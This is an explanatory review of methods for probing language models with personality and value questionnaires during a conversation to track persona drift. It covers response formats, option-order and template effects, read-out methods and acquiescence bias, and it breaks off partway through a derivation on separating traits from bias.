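# Response format effects when personality and value questionnaires are used as probes inside a dialogue

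## Questionnaire items as probes inside a conversation

A questionnaire probe is an item from a personality or values questionnaire that a researcher puts to a large language model in the middle of an unrelated conversation. The researcher uses the answer to measure what character the model shows at that point and whether it has changed since the start. Psychologists wrote the items for people, who rate how well a short description fits them, but any system that can read a statement and reply with a number can answer them.

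### Personas and persona drift

A persona is the character that a model presents in a conversation. Sometimes a researcher or user assigns it. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play students with weaker or stronger symptoms of ADHD, and defined a persona as the characteristics, behaviour and goals that a model is instructed to embody. A model also has a character when nobody assigns one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe how developers first train a model to predict text of every kind, then teach it to play one character, the helpful, honest and harmless "AI Assistant".

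Persona drift is a change in the character a model shows as a conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot different instructions and let them talk to each other. They found that LLaMA2-chat-70B strayed markedly from its instructions within eight rounds.

Researchers disagree about the baseline for measuring persona drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, define it as a growing distance from the assigned role. Lu and colleagues use the term for a model that slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is unusual for it. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, count only an observable change in how a model answers, relative to a matched reference, and assume nothing about a hidden "persona state" behind it.

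How a study defines the persona affects its findings. Lu and colleagues measured the persona from the model's internal activations and found that coding conversations kept their three models close to the default Assistant. Ding and colleagues put personal questions to 23 models after a long real coding session, and 17 of them answered noticeably less like an assistant. For example, a model that would normally disclaim any preference might name Python when asked for its favourite programming language. The studies used different models, session lengths and instruments, so the findings can both be right.

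### Checkpoints

To follow a persona over time, researchers measure it at chosen turns of the conversation, called checkpoints. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues set checkpoints after turns 3, 6 and 9 of a nine-turn conversation, and *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) follows the same schedule with simulated patients. Leins and colleagues had seven checkpoints in 28 turns. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues count a message and its reply as one turn, so their nine turns are 18 messages, whereas Leins and colleagues count every message as a turn.

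At a checkpoint, a researcher can ask the model about itself, which gives a self-report, or have judges rate what the model wrote, which gives an observer rating. Questionnaire self-reports are attractive partly because they need no judges. Leins and colleagues had four judge models rate 18 items at each of 8,400 checkpoints, for a total of 604,800 ratings. Self-reports would have needed a quarter as many. The amount of computation would not fall by as much, though, because a model answering a probe has to process the entire conversation so far, while those judges read only the last four messages.

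Questionnaires also produce numbers, which a researcher can subtract. Their wording stays identical from one checkpoint to the next, so a change in wording cannot explain a change in score. Human answers already exist for comparison. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) compares its models' answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

### Asking in a side copy

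Most researchers do not ask the probe in the conversation itself. They save the conversation as it stands at the checkpoint, open a copy, put the question there, record the answer and throw the copy away. The main conversation then resumes from the saved point as if nobody had asked anything. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating dialogues between models, write the procedure as two calls to the same model:

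A(0) = LM(Q | S)

A(t) = LM(Q | S, H(t))

Here Q is the probe, S is the system prompt (the standing instructions that define the persona) and H(t) is the dialogue before turn t. The calls differ only in the history, so a difference between A(0) and A(t) points to the history as its cause. Li and colleagues had achieved much the same thing in 2024 with a different method. After the conversation finished, they went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe and had the model answer again.

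The precaution matters because, if the questionnaire stayed in the conversation, the model would have dozens of statements about its own character in context for every later reply. At the next checkpoint, it could also see its earlier ratings and repeat them, which would look like stability. Ding and colleagues add that, for programming agents, a stray question would disturb the half-edited files and unfinished tool calls in the context.

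Asking the probe in a side copy keeps it from affecting the original conversation, but the conversation can still affect the answer. Because the question still arrives as an abrupt change of subject, Ding and colleagues open every probe with a sentence telling the model to set the coding task aside for a brief, unrelated question, and that sentence becomes part of the measuring instrument.

Asking the probe in a copy of the conversation leaves open what to compare the answer with. Luo and Laban compare it with the answer the model gave before the conversation began. Ding and colleagues object, in effect, that a model may answer differently after 30,000 characters just because of the length. They ask the same probe after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure, and they define the drift gap as the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

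### The Big Five and Schwartz's values

Most of the questionnaires that researchers borrow measure either personality traits or values. The standard description of personality is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait is deliberately broad. A University of Oregon guide explains that extraversion includes both talkativeness and assertiveness because talkative people are usually also assertive, although some people have only one of these qualities.

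The Big Five Inventory, or BFI, measures these traits with short phrases that complete the stem "I see myself as someone who...". The first item of the 44-item version is "is talkative". On the sheet in *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, the respondent writes a number beside it:

1 = disagree strongly, 2 = disagree a little, 3 = neither agree nor disagree, 4 = agree a little, 5 = agree strongly

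A Likert item is a statement rated on an ordered scale. The BFI-10 is a short form with ten items, while the IPIP-NEO-300 has 300 items that divide each trait into narrower facets, so a researcher can tell a talkative respondent from an assertive one.

A trait describes what someone is like, while a value is something they hold to be important. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is the one most often used with language models, defines values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance", that guide a person's life (quoted in Yun, Su and Wang, 2026, *AI and My Values*). The original theory has ten basic values and a later refinement has 19, among them security, power, benevolence and self-direction. They fall into four larger groups: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

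Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. For example, a person who prizes independence tends to care less about conformity. Rozen and colleagues used this structure to test coherence, since a model that rates opposite values as supremely important does not resemble any ordinary person.

Each item in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes another person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rozen and colleagues quote a benevolence item from the 57-item version, which describes someone who finds it important to "take care of people he/she is close to". *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a power item from the 40-item version, "It is important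 to her to be rich", which goes on to mention wanting money and expensive things.

| Instrument | Constructs | Items | Items per construct (average) | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-10 | 5 traits | 10 | 2 | 1–5 |
| BFI-44 | 5 traits | 44 | 8.8 | 1–5 |
| IPIP-NEO-300 | 5 traits, with facets | 300 | 60 | 1–5 |
| PVQ-21 | 10 values | 21 | 2.1 | 1–6 |
| PVQ-40 | 10 values | 40 | 4 | 1–6 |
| PVQ-RR | 19 values | 57 | 3 | 1–6 |

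A construct is the trait or value that a set of items is meant to measure.

### Scoring by hand

Agreement does not always mean more of the trait. "Is talkative" is a forward-keyed item for extraversion: the higher the rating, the more extraverted the respondent. "Is reserved" is reverse-keyed, and PsyToolkit, a platform for online psychology experiments, marks it so in its version of the inventory. Before averaging, the researcher turns reverse-keyed ratings round:

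recoded rating = (lowest point + highest point) − rating

On a scale from 1 to 5, a reverse-keyed item is recoded as 6 minus the rating. Suppose a model at the first checkpoint rates "is talkative" 4 and "is reserved" 1. The 1 becomes 6 − 1 = 5, and the extraversion score is (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5. A researcher who forgot to recode would get 2.5 and mistake an outgoing persona for a slightly withdrawn one.

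At the second checkpoint the model again gives "is talkative" a 4 but now gives "is reserved" a 3, which stays a 3 after recoding, so the score is 3.5. Extraversion has apparently fallen by a whole point, on a scale that spans only four, because one answer moved by two steps. On the BFI-44, which has eight extraversion items, the same change would lower the score by only 0.25. Short forms are convenient at checkpoints, but a change in one answer affects their scores much more.

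Questionnaire designers mix normally keyed and reverse-keyed items to guard against response bias, a tendency to answer in one direction regardless of an item's content. The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, since every portrait describes someone to whom the value matters, and its score is a plain average. Rozen and colleagues then subtract the respondent's average over all 57 items, which is called centring. Some users of the BFI add up the ratings instead of averaging them, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page recommends, so an extraversion score of 36 there equals an average of 4.5.

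### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same answer under the same conditions, and valid if that answer reflects what it is meant to measure. In a reliable questionnaire, the same item asked twice should get the same rating, items for the same trait should agree, and a short form should agree with the long one. Without reliability, a researcher cannot interpret a change between checkpoints. If a model rates "is talkative" 2 in one side copy of the conversation and 4 in an identical one, a two-point rise later in the conversation is not evidence of a real change.

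A probe can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model instructed to play an outgoing student may rate "is talkative" 5 at every checkpoint because the instructions are still in its context, even as its replies in the conversation shrink to a few words. The probe then reliably measures whether the model can restate its instructions. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues saw this pattern in their unscripted conversations, where self-reports held steady while observer ratings of the same personas declined. They caution that neither measure gives access to the model's internal state, and that even a perfectly stable persona may poorly represent the people it portrays.

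Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared models' questionnaire answers with their likely replies to users, though they did not test long conversations. They ranked the values and traits of eight open models once by questionnaire and once by the probability each model assigned to prewritten replies to real users' queries. Human raters had linked these replies to particular values and traits. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 rankings correlated at 0.74 on average, and the rankings from the two BFI versions at 0.77. The questionnaire and reply rankings correlated at only 0.31 for the PVQ-40 and 0.26 for the BFI-44.

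Models varied widely around these averages, from −0.50 to 0.90 for the BFI-44, which is unsurprising when each ranking has only five places. Still, the questionnaires agreed with each other far better than with anything else, the pattern expected of measures that are reliable but not valid. The replies are an indirect measure of behaviour, since the models did not write them.

### What every probe has to decide

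Even a researcher who has settled on an instrument still has to decide how to present it, and each decision can move the score.

Researchers first choose whether agreeing with an item means more or less of the trait, and how many items of each kind to include. They also choose the number of points on the response scale and the labels for those points. The BFI has five points, including a neutral middle, while the PVQ has six and no neutral option. The BFI's labels also vary between sources, with "disagree a little" on one sheet where the PhenX Toolkit's *Personality Traits* protocol has "disagree". A human respondent would hardly notice this difference, but a language model's answer depends on the exact text it is given.

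The options must also be listed either from low to high or from high to low. Song and colleagues used both orders and averaged the results. This is an example of counterbalancing, which means asking the same item in opposite formats so that the effect of the format cancels out.

Studies also differ in the form of answer they request. Rozen and colleagues told their models to give a rating "without elaborating". Luo and Laban instead asked three open questions, including "What motivates you at this stage of your life?", and calculated how far the meaning of each free-text answer had moved from the answer at the start. Open questions allow answers that don't fit any point on a rating scale, but they require a further method to turn text into a number.

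Finally, a prompt can contain one item or the whole questionnaire. Rozen and colleagues supplied all 57 PVQ items at once, so a model rating one item could see the other 56 and make its answers consistent. Asking each item separately removes that context, but with seven checkpoints it requires 399 copies of the conversation, each including the whole history up to its checkpoint.

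## Prompt wording, option order and reading out the answer

### From an item to a number

A researcher needs a template to turn an item such as "is talkative" into a question for a model. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) used one that gives the statement "You are talkative", asks how accurately it describes the model, lists five options from "A. Very Accurate" to "E. Very Inaccurate", and ends with "Answer:".

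The model then calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. The researcher needs a way to determine which option the model has chosen. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, supports three: reading the token probabilities, restricting what the model can write, and letting it write freely and classifying the text afterwards.

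With token probabilities, the researcher looks only at the first token after "Answer:". Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.45, C 0.10, D 0.04 and E 0.01, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The most probable option is B, which scores 4. Alternatively, the researcher can weight each score by its probability:

(5 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01) / 0.90 = 4.1

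The weighted version registers small shifts that would not change the top letter. According to *Survey Response Generation* (2025), the method assumes that the researcher can access the probabilities and that each option has a unique identifying token. "Very Accurate" and "Very Inaccurate" fail the second condition if the model has to write out the words, because both begin with "Very".

The model's first token may also not be an option letter. A model that would have written "My answer is B" puts most of its probability on "My", so the letter probabilities describe a reply it would rarely give. Refusals cause the same problem. Suppose the model puts 0.95 on "I", the start of a sentence about having no personal preferences, 0.03 on C and 0.02 on B. Rescaling the last two to add up to 1 gives a score of 3.4, which looks like an ordinary lukewarm answer, although the model would have refused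 19 times out of 20. A researcher can catch this by recording the total probability of the options.

Restricted generation can block every token except the permitted options, which prevents both malformed answers and refusals. A milder version only instructs the model to answer in a fixed format. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) compared three templates on five models in *R.U.Psycho?*, a framework for testing models with questionnaires. With plain instructions, like those a person would receive, their rule-based checks flagged 0.07% of replies as refusals or apologies and could not match another 1.99% to an option. With a template for answers in JSON, a structured data format, the figures fell to zero and 1.17%.

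Refusal rates in that test were low from the start, perhaps because every prompt assigned the model a persona. Lee and colleagues found far more refusals when they gave the BFI to GPT-3.5 and seven small open models. The eight models refused an average of 53.9% of the items when they could write freely and 30.8% in a multiple-choice setting. Two of them refused the entire inventory, while GPT-3.5 hardly ever refused.

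Free-text replies need a parser, a program that finds the chosen option. Schelb and colleagues first clean the text, then remove refusals, and then pass the rest to a "judge" that picks the closest option. They tried two judges, a rule that counts how often each option's number and label occur in the reply and a small language model that they trained for the task. On 484 replies that they had classified by hand, the counting rule did substantially better. But if a reply rejects options 1 and 4 and then chooses 5, the rule counts each number once and marks the answer as inconclusive. A cruder parser that looked for any capital A would record "As an AI, I have no personality" as option A, "Very Accurate".

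| Read-out | What happens to a refusal | What happens to a malformed answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Rescaling turns it into an ordinary score | It goes unnoticed, because the read-out stops after one token |
| Restriction to the options | The model has to choose an option anyway | It cannot occur |
| Parsing of free text | The answer is missing, if the parser recognises the refusal | The answer is missing, or the parser picks the wrong option |

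Missing answers then need their own rule. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, discard an entire run of a questionnaire if one answer is invalid. This keeps the data clean but can remove many runs. If a model gave an invalid answer to 2% of items at random, 59% of its runs on the 44-item BFI would contain at least one and be discarded.

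The read-outs sometimes agree. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, found no significant difference between the average of a model's written answers and the average derived from its probabilities. But they averaged over 2,500 versions of the prompt, and disagreements on single items can cancel out at that scale. A researcher who gives one version at each checkpoint cannot rely on this averaging.

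### Position, label and direction

Reversing the options sounds like a single change, but a list of options has three properties that can affect the answer. The position of an option is the line it stands on. Its label is what the model has to write to choose it, such as "A", "1" or "agree". The direction of the scale is whether later letters or higher numbers mean more agreement or less. A researcher can change each of these separately:

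| Version | First line | Last line | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Very accurate | E. Very inaccurate | |
| Lines reversed, each with its letter | E. Very inaccurate | A. Very accurate | Position |
| Letters reversed, wording in place | E. Very accurate | A. Very inaccurate | Direction |
| Wording reversed, letters in place | A. Very inaccurate | E. Very accurate | Position and direction |
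| Numbers instead of letters | 1. Very accurate | 5. Very inaccurate | Label |

One model might always choose the first line, while another always writes "A". Reversing the lines together with their letters changes the meaning of only the first model's answer, and reversing the letters while leaving the wording in place changes the meaning of only the second's. The usual test of option order reverses the wording under fixed letters, which changes the meaning of both answers and so cannot separate the two habits.

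In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) reversed the list of options in two of their three prompt templates. The third template has no list, so reversing it changes only the direction of the scale. It tells the model to rate each statement from 1 to 5, "with 1 being agree and 5 being disagree", and the reversed version swaps "agree" and "disagree".

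One of their agreeableness items is "Love to help others". Suppose the model answers 4 in both versions. In the original, 4 is near the "disagree" end of the scale, so the researcher recodes it as 6 − 4 = 2. In the reversed version, 4 is near the "agree" end and stays a 4. The same digit therefore gives a helpfulness score twice as high in the reversed version.

Something like this seems to have happened with ChatGPT, to which Gupta and colleagues gave the 300 items of the IPIP inventory:

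| Trait | 1 = agree | 1 = disagree | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.57 | 3.60 | 6.17 | 3.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.53 | 3.53 | 6.06 | 3.03 |
| Extraversion | 2.47 | 3.60 | 6.07 | 3.04 |
| Agreeableness | 2.68 | 3.22 | 5.90 | 2.95 |
| Neuroticism | 2.52 | 3.55 | 6.07 | 3.04 |

If a model writes the same digit for an item whichever way the scale runs, its two scores for that item add up to 6, even if the item is reverse-keyed. ChatGPT's five pairs of average scores each add up to nearly 6, which suggests that its digits hardly changed with the direction of the scale, although averages cannot prove this for each item.

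This reading assumes that the published scores for both versions run in the same direction, as they must to be comparable. If the ratings from the "1 = agree" version went into the averages without recoding, pairs adding up to 6 would instead mean that ChatGPT agreed with the statements equally in both versions and that the apparent shift came from the scoring. Researchers who reverse a scale therefore need to state how they recoded the ratings.

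### Measuring sensitivity to format

Lee and colleagues measure the effect of option order by the share of items whose answer changes. For a test with n items, they ask every item in both orders and calculate

option-order sensitivity = 1 − (1/n) × Σ Iᵢ

where Iᵢ is 1 if both versions of item i get the same answer and 0 if they don't. "Same" refers to the meaning of the answer and not to its letter. They define sensitivity to the template in the same way, except that three templates have to produce the same answer, and sensitivity to paraphrase by comparing each item with a reworded twin.

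They applied these measures to existing questionnaires and to their own test, TRAIT, which has 8,000 questions. Each TRAIT question describes a situation and offers four courses of action, two typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low in it. These are the average percentages for eight models on the Big Five:

| Test | Template | Option order | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 22.9 |
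| IPIP-NEO-300 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 24.5 |
| Anthropic-Eval (yes/no) | 27.2 | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| TRAIT | 31.6 | 33.5 | 24.5 |

On the BFI, reversing the options changed the answers to about 27 of the 44 items. Rewording the items had a much smaller effect, even though only rewording changes the content of the question.

The measure ignores the size of a change, so a move from "very accurate" to "moderately accurate" counts as much as a move to "very inaccurate". The result also depends on the number of possible answers, because a model answering at random would give different answers to 80% of five-point items but only 50% of yes/no items. Lee and colleagues compared levels of response to allow for chance, but a test with two levels still offers fewer ways to disagree. A model that always chose the middle option would get a perfect score of zero, because reversing the list leaves that option where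 it was.

Some of the changes may also be unrelated to format. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo the same 120 items three times with identical prompts and a temperature of zero. It gave the same answer all three times on only 86.7% of the items. Researchers need to measure this baseline variation before they can attribute a sensitivity score to option order.

### The dispute of 2023

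The first researchers to give personality questionnaires to language models mostly used one template each and did not check whether another would produce the same result. Gupta and colleagues tested ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 with templates from three earlier studies. One template labels the options with letters, another uses numbers, and the third has no list. On a scale from 1 to 5, ChatGPT's openness score was 4.48 with the first, 3.32 with the second and 2.57 with the third, so it went from well above the midpoint to slightly below it.

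They ran 30 significance tests on pairs of prompts for each model. The differences were significant in 29 tests for ChatGPT, 26 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, 24 for the 7-billion version and 19 for the 70-billion version. They described the option-order half of these tests inconsistently, once as comparing original prompts with reversed ones and once as comparing reversed prompts with each other. The counts are therefore good evidence that format matters, but they don't show much about the effect of option order alone. They argued that nobody can say which template is right because a self-assessment has no correct answer, and they recommended against using such questionnaires to measure a model's personality.

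Huang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after a much larger test. They combined five instruction templates, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of label (such as "A", "i" and "1") and two directions of the scale to make 2,500 versions of the BFI. In each version the model saw between 17 and 27 items at a time, in random order. For each setting, such as English, they compared the average score of the versions that used it with the average of the rest. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, only 7 of 135 comparisons differed by more than 0.15 points. About 3% of the versions were outliers, and nearly all of these combined numbered options, a descending scale and either Arabic or Chinese.

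They attributed the disagreement to Gupta and colleagues using the most likely of five or ten responses instead of the average. This seems to be a misreading, because Gupta and colleagues mention that procedure only as an alternative. They ran their tests at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model give its most probable answer directly. A more likely explanation is that the two teams asked different research questions. An average over 1,250 versions can be stable even if the individual versions are not, because deviations in opposite directions cancel.

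The spread across versions matters more to someone who will use only one of them. Huang and colleagues report standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.4 for the five traits, so two versions chosen at random would typically differ by about half a point. They consider this satisfactory because human scores vary more, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 0.9. But the human figures describe differences between people, while the model's figures describe one model answering the same questionnaire in different formats. A fairer comparison would be with the spread of one person's scores across all 2,500 versions.

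Gupta and colleagues cite research in which reversing the scale left people's personality scores unchanged. The two studies of models are compatible if GPT-3.5 had a stable average profile but a single prompt could produce scores some way from it.

### Later tests

Schelb and colleagues reversed the answer options in the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with four options each, numbered from 0 to 3 in order of severity. They renumbered the reversed options so that 3 became the healthiest answer, then converted the scores back to the original scale. Each model gave 5,250 responses while playing people with assigned names. With the options in their original order, the Qwen model scored in the normal range, GPT-4o mini in the range for mild mood disturbance and the Llama model in the range for moderate depression. After the reversal, the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell significantly,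 enough to change their severity categories, while Qwen's rose slightly.

A tendency to choose later lines or higher numbers would explain the two falling scores, since those options were the depressed ones in the first version and the healthy ones in the second. The design changed position and direction together, so it cannot show which mattered. Either way, a probe that used only the normal order would have indicated a depressed persona partly because of a numbering convention.

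Tosato and colleagues (AAAI 2026) used their PERSIST framework to test how much item order affects answers. They gave the BFI and a questionnaire on antisocial traits to 25 open models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters, shuffled the items into 250 different orders and collected more than two million responses. The models answered one item at a time at a temperature of zero, with the earlier questions and answers still in the context. Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on single questions. For comparison, a model that answers 4 in nine out of ten orders and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3.

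Averaging would remove most of this spread if it were independent across items. A standard deviation of 0.3 per item would shrink to about 0.1 in the mean of the BFI's eight extraversion items. It would not shrink much if an order that raised one answer also raised its neighbours, which is likely when every answer can influence the next. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, but their data show only that answers to questionnaires are unstable.

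They also reworded each item in 100 ways. This significantly increased the variability of the answers among the four largest models in the comparison, which had at least 50 billion parameters, but not among the 19 smaller ones. Rewriting human-specific items to suit a language model, for example changing "is depressed, blue" to "focuses on negative aspects", did not make the answers steadier.

They also found that when models reasoned step by step before answering, the answers usually varied more between runs, although in most of the model families the probability assigned to each individual answer went up. A researcher who treats a high token probability as a sign of a dependable answer could therefore be misled.

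### Earlier answers in the context

Sandhan and colleagues compared two ways of giving a 120-item Big Five questionnaire to seven models. In one, each item came in a fresh prompt, and in the other, the model saw all its earlier questions and answers. They repeated the questionnaire with the options in original, reversed and shuffled order, and counted the items on which all three answers agreed. Separately, they compared three wordings of the options, replacing "Strongly agree" with phrases such as "Completely Aligned".

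| Model | Identical prompts, fresh | Three option wordings, fresh | Three option orders, fresh | Three option orders, with earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.2 | 69.2 | 45.0 | 90.8 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 100 | 59.2 | 36.7 | 40.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 25.0 | 24.2 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 39.2 | 8.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.2 | 49.2 | 32.5 | 35.8 |
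| Llama-3.1-405B | 92.5 | 61.7 | 54.2 | 66.7 |

In most models, changing the order of the options reduced consistency more than changing their wording. Every model became more consistent across option orders when its earlier answers were in the context, but this did not always help with other format changes. GPT-4-Turbo answered consistently across three versions of the instructions on 52.5% of items without its earlier answers in the context, but on only 32.5% with them.

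The gain in consistency came partly from models imitating their earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues showed this by replacing all of a model's earlier answers with C, the neutral option, which the models had chosen for only two or three of the 120 items. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose C about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

This also helps reconcile the study with PERSIST, in which keeping the earlier answers made small models less stable. Sandhan and colleagues gave the items in the same order in every run of their main comparison, so a model that imitated its previous answers would tend to reproduce the same series of answers. In PERSIST, Tosato and colleagues shuffled the items, so each run built up a different series to imitate. When Sandhan and colleagues did vary the order, the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B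 changed considerably, especially when all the items for one trait were grouped together, while those of the two GPT models hardly changed.

A researcher who gives a questionnaire item by item at a checkpoint therefore has to choose between two kinds of error. If each item gets its own side copy of the dialogue, the answers depend more on the format of the options. If the items share one copy, the answers can also depend on each other, so the items should either come in the same order at every checkpoint or be shuffled many times.

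Sandhan and colleagues consider a model's answers more representative when its earlier answers stay in context, and they offer some evidence. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters whose personalities human annotators had rated. Keeping the earlier answers reduced the average error from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo. Choosing options at random gave an error of 8.21, so neither method captured the characters very well.

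### What averaging over both orders removes

Counterbalancing is the standard remedy for option-order effects, and a short calculation shows when it works. Suppose that an item's content would produce the rating t, and that the format adds d in one order and subtracts it in the other. Once both ratings run in the same direction, their average is

((t + d) + (t − d)) / 2 = t

and the format effect disappears. Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to token probabilities. They ask each TRAIT question in two arrangements, with the high-trait actions under A and C in one and under B and D in the other, average the probability of each action over the two, and count the action with the highest average as the model's answer.

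Averaging the two ratings removes the format's effect only if the format shifts them equally far in opposite directions, which it cannot do at the end of a scale. On a five-point scale, if the true rating t is 5 and the shift d is 1, the first rating stays at 5, the second is 4, and the average is 4.5. A persona with extreme traits will therefore look slightly milder than it is.

Reversing the options also leaves the middle one in the middle, so averaging over the two orders does not remove a tendency to choose or avoid "neither accurate nor inaccurate". It does not remove a bias toward agreeing with statements regardless of their content either, since that bias depends on the item's wording and not on the order of the options.

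More seriously, averaging produces a plausible number even when the answers contain no information about the trait. A model that writes the same digit in both directions always averages exactly 3, whichever digit it is. In the ChatGPT example, all five averages lie between 2.95 and 3.09. The underlying scores suggest that the model barely took account of the scale, although the averages alone could describe a balanced personality.

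Counterbalancing the option order also does not remove the effect of the template. Averaging both orders in Gupta and colleagues' figures gives ChatGPT an openness of 4.26 with lettered options, 3.50 with numbered ones and 3.09 without a list. The largest gap between templates shrinks from 1.91 to 1.17 points, which is still more than most researchers would accept as measurement error. To remove this effect, a researcher would have to average over several templates, as Huang and colleagues did, which multiplies the number of side copies. Asking in both orders already doubles the side copies in the PVQ example from 399 to 798.

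Half the difference between the two orders is worth reporting alongside their average, because the average doesn't show how much they disagree. For ChatGPT's openness without a list, the average is 3.09 and half the difference, the format effect, is 0.52. A change of 0.3 between two checkpoints would be smaller than this format effect, which readers couldn't tell from the average alone.

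## Acquiescence and the bias toward one end of the scale

A model that rates both "is talkative" and "is reserved" 4 out of 5 has agreed with two contradictory statements. This tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content is called acquiescence, and averaging over both option orders does not remove it.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found something similar in language models. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, they gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They recoded the reverse-keyed answers, then subtracted the average of those answers from the average of the forward-keyed ones. A respondent who pays attention to content should get about the same average from both sets. The difference averaged close to zero among a million people who took the questionnaire online, but it was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5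 for the other two models.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this idea into a formula for a single answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the rating before any recoding, and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. θ is the respondent's trait, on the same scale as the ratings. The bias b is positive if the respondent leans toward the agreeing end and negative if they lean toward the disagreeing end, and ε is noise that differs from item to item.

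Putting in the two values of k gives

forward-keyed: x = θ + b + ε

reverse-keyed: x = 2m − θ + b + ε

A stronger trait raises the first rating and lowers the second, while a stronger bias raises both. Over many items the noise averages out, which leaves a forward mean F and a raw reverse mean R:

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

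θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

If a model's ratings average 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones, its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4 and its bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The persona is only slightly extraverted, and most of its agreement with the forward-keyed items comes from the bias. On the measure Sühr and colleagues used, this model would score 4.2 − (6 − 3.4) = 1.6, which is twice the bias. Their results therefore correspond to biases of 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two models.

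A model that gives the same rating to every item has F = R, so its estimated trait is always 3. If it always answers 4, its estimated bias of 1 shows that something is wrong, but if it always answers 3, its estimated bias is 0 and its scores match those of a persona that really is average.

### How much of the bias reaches the score

The usual questionnaire score is an average over all items after recoding. Recoding turns a reverse mean of 2m − θ + b into θ − b, so the bias now has the opposite sign. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is

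(1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p)b

The model in the example would get very different extraversion scores from questionnaires that differ only in their mix of items:

| Reverse-keyed items | Factor (1 − 2p) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.2 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| 4 of 8 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 5 of 8 | −0.25 | 3.2 |
| All | −1 | 2.6 |

The persona looks outgoing if all the items are forward-keyed and slightly withdrawn if all are reverse-keyed. A questionnaire with equal numbers of each recovers the trait because the bias cancels out. The IPIP-NEO-300 is nearly balanced, with 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items for neuroticism, so a bias of 0.8 would raise that score by only 0.08. The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, so the full bias is added to every score.

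The formula also applies to the difference between scores at two checkpoints. Subtracting one score from the other removes a constant bias, but a bias that changes during the conversation looks like a change in the trait unless half the items are reverse-keyed.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues wanted to know whether models differ from each other mainly in their traits or mainly in their biases. Their test uses the correlation between F and R across respondents. If respondents differ mostly in extraversion, those with a high forward mean will have a low reverse mean, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mostly in bias, those with a high forward mean will also have a high reverse mean, and the correlation will be positive. In terms of variances,

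Cov(F, R) = σ²(b) − σ²(θ)

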